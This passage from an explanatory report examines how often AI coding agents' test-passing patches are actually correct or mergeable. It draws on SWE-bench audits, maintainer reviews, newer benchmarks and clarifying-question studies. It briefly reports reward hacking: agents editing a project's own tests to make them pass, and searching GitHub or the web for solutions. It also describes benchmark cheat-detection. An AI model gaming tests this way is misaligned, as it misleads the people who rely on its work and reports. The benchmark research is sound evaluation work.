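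The agent Trae updated only `escape`. If a web address contained an apostrophe, `urlize` would then leave the new code in the middle of the address, and the link could lead to the wrong place. The patch passed the benchmark's tests because they checked that `escape` produced the new code but never ran `urlize` on the result. Li and colleagues' system added a test that runs the two functions together and checks the finished link, and Trae's patch failed it.

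Their system, PROBE, works somewhat like SWE-ABS. It makes incorrect versions of the reference patch, both with a language model and with 32 fixed rules such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". On 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one incorrect version passed the original tests, which means those tests have gaps. The figure doesn't directly measure how often agents write incorrect code that passes the tests.

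Li and colleagues studied 77 of these tasks to see what the tests had missed. In 43 of them, the tests used too few inputs. In 15, they skipped one of the paths through the changed code, and in 13 they ran the right code but checked the result too loosely. In the other six, the tests didn't account for the program's environment, such as a setting that already had a value. In one task with too few inputs, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the original test inputs gave the same result whether the program rounded a number or just cut off its decimals. An invoicing program with the same gap in its tests could pass them and still charge the wrong amount.

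PROBE uses two checks to remove overly strict tests. First, it rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables, and discards any new test that then fails, because that test depends on how the code is written. A test like the one for 42 characters would still pass, because the rewritten patch keeps that limit, so PROBE also uses a language model to screen the tests for arbitrary requirements. Together these checks removed 302 of 1,316 tests.

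The remaining tests rejected 329 patches from ten leading agents, whose scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. Two researchers examined 66 of the rejected patches and judged all of them incorrect, although they call one case ambiguous elsewhere in the paper. This is better evidence than the sorting exercise for SWE-ABS, because they checked whether each patch had been rejected fairly.

### Which estimates can be compared?

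The estimates range from under 8% to nearly 20%, partly because they count different things:

| Study | Passing patches examined | What counted against a patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251, from one agent | Researchers judged it incorrect | 12.75% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three agents | It failed the project's other tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Incorrect, estimated from a sample | About 11% |
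| Yu and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 agents | It failed the revised tests | 19.8%, or 15.2% without 53 tasks |
| Li and colleagues | About 3,850, from ten agents | It failed the added tests | About 8.5% |

In their audit of 33 studies and reports, published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues decline to average such figures because the studies use different patches and define errors differently. Most of the studies also use the same 500 tasks, so they do not independently confirm each other. If the patches stay the same, adding tests can lower the number that pass but cannot raise it, so a falling score alone does not show that the rejected patches were wrong.

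Two methods can be compared when they are applied to the same patches. Wang and colleagues checked their 877 patches in two ways. The project's other tests flagged 68 and the search for differences flagged 260, with only 45 in common. SWE-ABS and PROBE both tested the patches from Trae's highest-scoring leaderboard entry. SWE-ABS lowered the entry's score by 16.6 points and PROBE lowered it by 6.4. Since the patches were the same, the gap comes entirely from the tests. PROBE added tests to only 211 tasks and used a smaller model to write them, which probably explains part of the gap.

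Even a single method can give different results. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier system for adding tests, identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. *UTBoost* also reported that the benchmark's grading program sometimes misread the test results, and according to Wu and colleagues, correcting this changed the verdict on 79 patches. UTBoost rejected about 1% of the passing patches when Yu and colleagues compared it with SWE-ABS, and about 3%, or 129 patches, when Li and colleagues ran it with a newer model on their ten agents. Only 14 of those 129 were among the 329 that PROBE rejected.

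Each method seems to miss many errors that another finds, and some also reject correct patches. Between one in twelve and one in five passing patches on SWE-bench Verified seem to be wrong, and the lowest estimates are probably too low. The patches come from models that are at least about a year old, and newer models may do better.

### What is a pass worth?

A company that relies on tests wants to know how likely a change is to be correct once it has passed. That depends on three numbers:

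- *p* is the share of the agent's changes that are correct before any testing.
- *s* is the share of correct changes that the tests accept.
- *f* is the share of wrong changes that the tests accept.

Out of all the agent's changes, a share *ps* are correct and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. The probability that a passing change is correct is the first group divided by both groups together:

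P(correct given pass) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose the tests accept every correct change (*s* = 1) and a fifth of the wrong ones (*f* = 0.2). The table shows what happens if the agent attempts 100 ordinary tasks and 100 hard ones:

| | Ordinary tasks (*p* = 0.6) | Hard tasks (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes, all accepted | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong changes | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong changes accepted | 8 | 18 |
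| All accepted changes | 68 | 28 |
| Share of accepted changes that are correct | 88% | 36% |

The tests are equally accurate in both columns, but a change that passes is much less likely to be correct on the hard tasks because many more of the changes are wrong to begin with. For 95% of accepted changes to be correct, the tests could accept about 8% of the wrong changes on the ordinary tasks but only 0.6% on the hard ones. Rejecting some correct changes slightly lowers the share of accepted changes that are correct. If the tests accepted only 80% of correct changes, the last row would read 86% for the ordinary tasks and 31% for the hard ones.

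Letting the agent retry until a change passes the tests does not make a passing change more likely to be correct. If each attempt is independent and has the same chances, the first change to pass on a hard task is still correct only 36% of the time, but every hard task now ends with a pass.

The 19.8% from SWE-ABS is the share of passing patches that the revised tests rejected, whereas *f* is the share of all wrong patches that passed the original tests. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of *f*. Thirty agents attempted 500 tasks each. Of these 15,000 attempts, 3,959 failed the original tests and 2,184 passed them but failed the revised ones. If all 6,143 were wrong and the rest were correct, *f* is 2,184/6,143, or about 0.36. The same calculation with PROBE's figures gives 0.22, so the 0.2 in the example is fairly optimistic.

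*f* also seems to depend on which model wrote the code. Yu and colleagues tested a range of models with the same simple agent software. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% with the original tests and 58.0% with the revised ones. If the revised tests are right, 42% of its attempts were wrong, and 39% of those passed the original tests. The much weaker Llama 4 Scout went from 8.0% to 5.6%, so only about 2.5% of its wrong attempts passed the original tests. A strong model's wrong code is probably usually closer to correct than a weak model's, so it takes more careful tests to catch.

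As a result, the strong model's passing patches were only a little more likely to survive the revised tests: about 78% of Opus's did, compared with 70% of Scout's, even though Opus solved ten times as many tasks. A company that measures how well its tests catch one agent's mistakes can't assume they will work as well on a more capable agent. It also can't assume that *f* is the same for easy and hard tasks. The 36% in the example would be too pessimistic if an agent's mistakes on hard tasks are easier to spot, and too optimistic if they are harder.

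Small risks also add up, because a business system consists of many changes. If each of ten passing changes has an 88.2% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.882¹⁰, or about 29%. But errors may come in groups. An agent that misunderstands a discount rule could repeat the mistake in the checkout, the invoices and the refunds. Grouping makes it more likely that all ten changes are correct, but the average is still about 1.2 wrong changes in ten, so the sets that do contain errors contain more of them on average.

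## Would experienced developers accept the code that passes?

A careful developer may reject a change even if it behaves correctly. Suppose the online shop's agent implements the 10% discount correctly but writes the rule three times, in the checkout, the invoices and the refunds. Every test passes and every customer pays the right price. When the shop raises the threshold from £100 to £150, somebody has to update all three copies. If they miss the one in the refunds, the shop will refund the wrong amounts. A reviewer who noticed the duplication would probably ask for a single shared rule before accepting the change.

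Programmers call a change mergeable if it is good enough to become part of the project. In open-source projects, developers called maintainers make that decision, and they consider how easy the code will be to maintain as well as what it does. They can therefore reject a patch that passes the tests.

### Four maintainers review 296 patches

The most direct measurement is a March 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests on GitHub and said whether they would merge each one or request changes. GPT-5 and four Claude models wrote the patches, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's hidden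 tests as rejected and used the maintainers' verdicts for the rest.

METR mixed 47 of the human-written reference patches, all of which the projects had already merged, in with the AI patches, and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, though on average they rated them as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Reviewers seem to agree fairly well on whether a patch is nearly good enough, but less well on the last details.

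To allow for this, METR reports each score as a percentage of the human baseline. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than the test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

In METR's study, five models attempted 95 tasks each, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) passed the tests. The share that maintainers would merge was 34.9 points lower, at about 21%. They therefore accepted a little under 40% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. Even after adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected human patches, nearly half of the agents' passing patches would fall short.

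The standard error does not include the uncertainty in the baseline, which is based on only 47 patches. The baseline's 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 18 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, because their projects already contained them, which would make the baseline too high and the agents' adjusted scores too low. The gap is too large for these two problems to explain it fully, but 24.2 points is only a rough estimate of its size. The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so it is hard to tell whether the project's standards or that reviewer's were strict.

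METR also converted the scores into task lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but it had an even chance of writing code the maintainers would accept only on tasks of about 8 minutes. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

### Which rejections were about bugs?

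The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not resolve the issue properly, or has bugs.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch causes a failure elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, for instance, or ignores the project's standards.

A patch that fails in its core function or breaks other code is defective, so passing it was a false accept. A patch that fails on quality may still behave perfectly, and tests of behaviour can't be expected to reject it. METR's "nearly half" therefore measures something broader than the estimates that between one in twelve and one in five passing patches are wrong. Those estimates are the relevant ones for a company that wants to know how often its customers will see a wrong price. METR's figure also matters if the company has to maintain the code for ten years.

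The reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed at their core function. With Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models now failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

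Some quality problems have no effect now but can cause bugs when the code is changed later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a C++ project in which the agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the other lines straight to the error stream. `LOG_WARNING` currently writes to the error stream too, so the user sees the correct message. If a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each of these warnings. The maintainer who wrote the task treats this as a reason to refuse the patch.

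### Conditions that helped or hurt the agents

METR gave each agent one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. The human patches in the baseline are the final versions. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents cannot write mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

The reviewers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, but they could not run any themselves. They may therefore have missed some problems and worried needlessly about others.

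Other choices favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although many projects would reject a change without tests. It also removed leftover debugging files from the patches. The tasks were small too, and the human patches for them changed about 17 lines on average.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable, which assumes that the tests never reject good code. It had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more unfair tests, and METR did not pick its 31 patches at random. Still, correcting for that one case in 27 made little difference to the results.

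The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Evidence on later models comes from benchmarks designed to automate a maintainer's judgement.

### FrontierCode turns review comments into rules

FrontierCode belongs to Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Lu and colleagues worked with more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task and listed their requirements for a solution. Each requirement is either a blocker, which a solution must meet before they would merge it, or a non-blocker, such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all requirements it meets.

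Some of the checks go beyond ordinary tests. If the agent wrote its own tests, the grader runs them on the original code. They must fail there, because a test that passes before the fix does not detect the problem. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model adapts the reference tests to the names the agent chose, so that a good solution is not rejected for an unexpected function name. The task writers also tried to get lazy solutions past their own graders, and wrote valid alternatives to see whether the graders would wrongly reject them.

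Cognition advertises an 81% improvement in accuracy, but its announcement describes this in one place as fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. False positives are only one kind of misclassification, so it is unclear what the number measures.

When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Version 1.1 added a penalty for cheating. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

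Scores fell on the new version, some much more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Its gap behind Opus 5.5 grew from about 10 points to about 28 once the graders demanded more care.

The share of solutions that maintainers would merge may differ from the 45.5% score. A solution can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so the share that clears the blockers is at least as high as the score. The standard may also be stricter than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition uses a reference solution that differs from the change the project merged, and when it reviewed those merged changes, it often found edge cases that the original developers had missed.

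### ExpertCrowd-SWE tests its graders with bad patches

FrontierCode relies on language models to judge some aspects of quality. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) depends much more on checks that a computer can run. Seventeen engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance specialists, wrote the benchmark's 100 tasks for code bases they know well. A typical request is 148 words long, and the engineer's solution typically changes 471 lines.

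Each grader has a list of criteria whose weights add up to 1. A run normally scores the sum of the weights for the criteria it meets. If it breaks a "gate", such as a rule against changing the project's own tests, it scores 0. If it fails a "blocker", meaning it lacks an essential property, its score is capped, so a run that earns 0.85 might be cut to 0.60.

The researchers tested the graders before using them. On every task, the author's solution had to score 1, while the untouched code and a change that only added a comment had to score 0. For nearly half of the tasks, they also used more demanding control patches:

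| Control patch | What the grader had to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A valid solution unlike the author's | Pass it | 35 |
| A lazy or empty change | Give it a low score | 42 |
| A cheat, such as editing the tests or handling only the inputs that the grader uses | Fail it | 30 |

The valid alternatives test whether the graders reject correct code, and the lazy and cheating patches test whether they accept code that should fail. SWE-bench had no comparable checks. But most ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks have no cheating patch, and the researchers have not yet measured how often their graders disagree with an independent judge.

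Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. These scores include partial credit, and only 26.6% of Opus's runs and 23.4% of Astra's earned full marks. No other model did so in more than 8.6% of its runs. The researchers chose the final tasks because current models did poorly on them, so the agents would probably do better on a company's everyday requests.

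Style explains very little of the shortfall, because language models judge less than 1% of the weight in this benchmark. In about three quarters of their runs, the two best models left out or broke some behaviour that the requesting engineer considered part of the job. Across all the models, about one run in ten also lost credit through a blocker or a gate. In some of these runs, the agent had edited the project's own tests to make them pass.

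### Senior SWE-Bench writes tests to fit the solution

A fixed test only works if the solution's interface matches what the test was written to call, so a correct solution to the pylint task could fail for not using the name `get_annotation`. SWE-Bench Pro included such names in its requests, but this made them long and unlike the requests people usually write.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with requests that read like messages to a colleague. One request uses 549 characters to describe the symptoms of a database log that keeps growing, and doesn't name a function to fix. When the task is to build a feature, a second AI system, the validation agent, reads the finished solution and writes tests for it, following an expert's instructions that the agent doing the task never sees. For the pylint task, such an agent could see that the new function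 was called `read_type_hint` and then test the diagrams.

The expert still decides what has to be true, and the validation agent only works out how to check it in this particular code. Snorkel AI tests this setup on each task by running the validation agent three times on the reference solution and three times on unchanged code, and drops the task if the verdicts are wrong. This test is fairly easy to pass because it doesn't include plausible solutions with a subtle mistake, which strong models tend to produce.

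Snorkel AI publishes two solve rates for each model. The "basic" rate is the share of runs that pass all the behaviour tests. The "tasteful" rate also requires the solution to meet other standards, such as not being too bloated and following the project's conventions. Two language models judge part of this by comparing the code with an expert's solution. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best tasteful rate, 39.3%, but its basic rate is 61.8%, so more than a third of its solutions that pass the tests fail the other standards.

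The tasks come from public pull requests, so agents may be able to look up the solutions. On the launch leaderboard, Snorkel AI reported detecting reward hacking, such as searching GitHub, and removing 26 tasks from a score.

### What happens when agents build on their own code?

Reviewers object to untidy code mainly because somebody will have to change it later. None of these benchmarks tests such changes, but *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents extend their own programs repeatedly.

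Each of the 36 problems has between three and eight stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. It then extends the tool to support two more languages, search by the structure of the code, fix some of what it finds and finally support three further languages. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but it has no memory of writing that code. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it at later checkpoints. Hidden tests check the new features and everything from the earlier checkpoints.

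None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. That rate is low partly because an early mistake counts again at each later checkpoint. It rises to 28.1% if only the tests for the newest features count, and to 66.8% if only the behaviour that the specification explicitly describes counts. Most of GPT-5.5's failures therefore came from error handling, cases it had to infer and damage to older features.

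Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity has piled up in functions that are already complicated. They first give each function *f* a "mass":

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. A function with 16 lines and a complexity of 5 has a mass of 20, while one with 100 lines and a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200. A program with only those two functions would have an erosion of 200/220, or 0.91.

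Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity in about as many. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 human-run Python projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' programs and 0.19 in the human projects. The agents' code also deteriorated several times faster per step, but that comparison is weaker because the steps were different. Each step for an agent was a whole new set of features, while each step for a human project was the interval between two sampled commits, which may have involved much less or much more new work.

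TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, an opinion piece by Hypersequent's chief executive, discusses an earlier version of the benchmark with 20 problems, on which the best rate was 17.2%. The article adds that companies now also use AI to maintain their tests. A test suite could decay in the same way, with copied steps and weaker checks, while every test still passed. Orlanski and colleagues did not study test suites, but the risk is plausible, and such decay would damage the oracle as well as the code.

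### Is the gap closing?

METR found that the agents' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers graded the work than when tests did (standard error 5.5). This suggests the gap is widening, but the evidence is weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

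Those models all predate the improvement that many programmers noticed at the end of 2025. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter on AI engineering, sees a sharp acceleration going into that December in the results on one of FrontierCode's three sets of tasks. The current leaderboard of Snorkel AI is more useful for measuring the gap, because it has both a basic and a tasteful rate for each model, and all the models use the same simple agent software:

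| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Gap in points | Share of working solutions that are also tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 24.3 | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 23.1 | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 19.0 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 23.2 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 28.7 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 13.7 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 27.4 | 56% |
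| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 22.5 | 64% |

Working solutions from the newer models are clearly more likely to be mergeable than those from GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.7. Most of that gain came with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and the mergeable share of working solutions has moved up and down since. For OpenAI's models, the gap between the percentage of solutions that work and the percentage that are mergeable has hardly changed, because more of their solutions now work. With only 100 tasks and different effort settings, differences of a few points mean little. The best models still write a good deal of working code that a strict reviewer would send back.

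### Ability or missing instructions?

Nobody told the agents in METR's study what each project's maintainers prefer. A new employee would also make mistakes on the first day, and would make fewer after reading the style guide. If missing information explained the whole gap between code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept, a company could close it by writing better instructions.

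Orlanski and colleagues tested part of this idea. They gave three OpenAI models a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, such as needless code and over-engineering. Verbosity fell by about a third, and erosion by a third to a half or more. In most cases, though, the code started out better but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, so the instructions improved the style without teaching the agents to plan for change. The code was also no more correct. The share of checkpoints at which GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, although the other two models lost little or nothing.

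ExpertCrowd-SWE provides evidence about correctness. Its tasks may not depend on facts missing from both the request and the repository, and each model attempted every task five times. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts on only 9. On the other 38, the same request led to full marks on only some attempts. Lucky guesses may explain a few of these, but most look like failures of reliability, which longer instructions would not necessarily fix. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, earning full marks at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15.

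Missing instructions explain much of the poor style, while the omissions and broken features that ExpertCrowd-SWE detects have more to do with the agent's ability. A failure to follow a convention visible in the code could fall under either explanation, because a thorough agent could discover the convention without being told. Cognition tests whether agents find such conventions, reasoning that users want to make an informal request without having to correct the result repeatedly.

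All of these studies grade the agent's work without giving it a chance to revise in response to a reviewer's comments. In a company that allows such revisions, more of the code would eventually become mergeable, but each round would take up some of the expert attention that automated tests were supposed to save.

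## Why are business requirements hard to turn into automatic checks?

Somebody could write down some of the instructions that coding agents lack, such as a project's naming conventions, but others depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. A business rule can look complete until a programmer tries to write a test for it, because the test needs one exact expected result and the rule may allow several.

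### Four totals for one basket

Suppose a customer of the online shop buys three items at £33.35 each. They come to £100.05, and the rule is still "10% off orders over £100". The amount to pay depends on choices that the rule leaves open:

| Threshold applies to | Rounding | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each item | None needed | £100.05 |
| The order | Each line, before adding | £90.06 |
| The order | The total, half up | £90.05 |
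| The order | The total, half to even | £90.04 |

If the £100 threshold applies to each item, there is no discount, because no single item costs more than £100. If it applies to the whole order, each item costs £30.015 after the discount. Rounding that to £30.02 and multiplying by three gives £90.06. Taking 10% off the order total instead gives £90.045, exactly halfway between two amounts in whole pence. The rule usually taught in school rounds a half up, to £90.05. Rounding half to even gives £90.04, because its last digit is even. Over many orders, this keeps the halves from all going in the shop's favour.

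Each of these is defensible. Rounding by line makes the lines on the receipt add up to the total, while rounding once keeps the total closer to exactly 10% off. A program that rounds the discount on each line (£3.335 becomes £3.34) and then subtracts it produces a fifth candidate, £90.03.

The shop's two earlier tests, with one £120 item and with two £60 items, don't determine which rounding rule is correct. Both expect £108, and every program that applies the threshold to the order produces that total, however it rounds. An agent could write a third test in seconds, but only the business can supply the expected total. A penny's difference matters less to the customer than to the accounts department, whose records won't match if the checkout and the invoices round differently.

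### Where the difficulty comes from

Ambiguous wording is only one reason why a requirement resists checking, and the remedy depends on the reason:

| Difficulty | Example at the shop | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | "Orders over £100" | A better model can spot it, but a person has to choose if no other evidence settles it |
| Rules nobody wrote down | Customers may change only their own orders | Often a better model, if the code or records contain clues; otherwise a person who knows the rule |
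| Changing rules in contracts or law | A new VAT rate | Mostly a better document, with the dates on which each version applies |
| People who disagree | Sales wants a generous discount, finance a narrow one | A decision by someone with authority over both |
| Wishes that form on seeing the software | The owner dislikes how the discount looks on the receipt | A person's decision, after seeing a working version |

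*ClarifyCodeBench*, by Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), lists ten forms of ambiguity in requirements, including undefined terms, boundary cases, rounding and tie-breaking. A requirement can also leave out a value. For example, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), includes a database question about "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop must be to count as quick. A model can't work out that limit from the question alone, however well it reasons.

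A better model is more likely to help with unwritten rules. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a checkout that keeps timing out. The user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But according to the request logs, a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a simple retry would usually charge the customer twice. The user didn't know that double charging was a risk, so they didn't ask the agent to prevent it, but an agent that reads the logs can infer this requirement.

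Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real sessions between users and agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project, so a better model could have found them without help. The rest had to come from the user.

A change in the law can make a correct test wrong. The UK's standard VAT rate rose from 17.5% to 20% on 4 January 2011. A test that checked for a price of £117.50 on goods costing £100 before VAT became wrong for new sales but stayed right for refunds of earlier ones. A table of rates and the dates they applied solves that problem. Contracts can be harder to turn into tests, because two companies may read the same clause differently and then have to agree on a reading or go to court.

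Business requirements can conflict when people inside a company disagree. In one HiL-Bench example, one requirement gives administrators a special privilege and guidance from another source denies it. A model can detect the conflict, but it has no authority to decide which department's rule to follow.

It is hard to measure how often people work out what they want only after work has begun. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who use coding agents. Among sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, it classed only 4.6% as involving "mind changers", who redirect the goal midway, compared with 8.0% of the other sessions. These developers know software well, so a shop owner might change course more often.

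### Verification and validation

Requirements engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the program are what people wanted.

A mathematical proof checks code against its specification for all possible inputs, as Lahiri notes. But if the specification applies the threshold to each item and the shop meant the whole order, even code with a valid proof will overcharge customers. In *Quality Assurance, Errors, and AI*, Loukides (2024) counts "correctly implementing a specification that doesn't reflect what the customer needs" among the most important bugs.

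Proving code correct for ordinary users requires turning their descriptions into formal specifications. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) defines a correct program as one the user would accept. Its method assumes an oracle that converts the user's description into the formal specification that matches it best, so the guarantee applies only if that conversion is right.

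A test that verifies the code can also validate the requirement, depending on where its expected result came from. If an agent derives £90.05 from a written specification, the test checks that the code follows the specification. If the finance director looks at the basket and confirms that the customer should pay £90.05, the test also validates the requirement, at least for that basket.

### Do agents notice the gap and ask?

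The simplest way to validate a requirement is to ask the user. Several research groups have tested whether agents do this. They remove information from a task and give the agent a simulated user who can supply it.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened the issues in SWE-bench Verified and tested whether models would ask questions. The models almost never asked any unless explicitly encouraged to, even when the request was severely incomplete. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4, could tell complete issues from shortened ones 89% of the time, but only after a prompt told it that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the prompts, though both models are now old.

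Newer models still ask too few clarifying questions. Fang and colleagues built the ClarifyCodeBench tasks by deleting one to three details from programming problems and recording the question that would recover each detail. A follow-up paper, *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave these tasks to GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort. The model asked only 15% of the necessary questions, though 59% of the questions it did ask were necessary. More reasoning may not help much, since turning on extended reasoning in the original ClarifyCodeBench experiments made Claude Sonnet 4.5 no better at asking.

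HiL-Bench makes the task harder by hiding gaps that an agent finds only after it starts work. Each of its 300 tasks has missing, ambiguous or contradictory information in several places. With every gap filled, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks and 69.1% of the software tasks within three attempts. When it had to decide for itself what to ask, those rates fell to 39.3% and 9.4%. A large drop was inevitable if the agent didn't ask, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never pass without the missing facts. More tellingly, Opus asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% in the software tasks.

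In another run, Opus could read the database tasks and ask questions but couldn't inspect the data, and it found only 11% of the gaps. Questions based on the written request alone would therefore miss most of what an agent needs to know.

### How much does an answer help?

The closest experiment to commissioned business software comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*. They based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request, inspects the files and questions a simulated client. It then builds the software without further help, and acceptance tests check the result. Two of the cheaper models also did the tasks with no client at all and with the complete requirements from the start:

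| Tasks passed | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Answers clearly help a lot, but neither model asked for everything it needed. Across the study's nine models, the agents stopped asking questions when the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 88.5% of the individual requirements but passed only 67% of the tasks, because a task counts as passed only if the software meets all of its requirements.

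The agents also didn't always understand what the client told them. When Li and colleagues questioned them about requirements that the client had fully explained, between 2.8% and 6.4% of their answers were incorrect, and others were incomplete.

When Li and colleagues let the same two models keep asking questions while they coded, pass rates fell to 26% for Luna and 13% for GLM, even though gaps come to light during the work. They suggest that the agents mixed up new answers with assumptions already built into the code. Stronger models may cope better. The result is compatible with HiL-Bench because agents in the standard SWE-Clar procedure can inspect the existing files before and between their questions, and only have to finish asking before they start to build.

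The simulated client is more helpful than most real ones. It has the complete requirements, which never change, and a second model checks every reply. The second model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and 46% of those changed from wrong to right. A real client may not know the answer, or may give a wrong one that nobody corrects.

Liu and colleagues designed their benchmark, TiGanEval, around users who don't know all their requirements in advance. Each of its 64 tasks has five requirements, and the opening instruction covers at most two. The agent can discover the rest by reading the code, checking the records or running experiments. If it misses one, the simulated user sees the consequence, such as a double charge, and complains. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 64.1% of the tasks when it received a full specification. When it started with the partial instruction, it succeeded on 10.9% on the first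 attempt and 29.7% within four attempts.

The complaints helped less than they could have because agents often fixed the reported case and left the general rule broken. At the shop, this would be like correcting the total for three items at £33.35 without changing how the program rounds. Liu and colleagues also audited 100 failed runs and found that in 72 the main problem was how the agent handled the evidence. In 21 of the runs, the violation appeared when the agent tried out the program, but the agent changed nothing. All of these requirements were designed to be discoverable, so better models should be able to eliminate these failures.

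### Asking with examples

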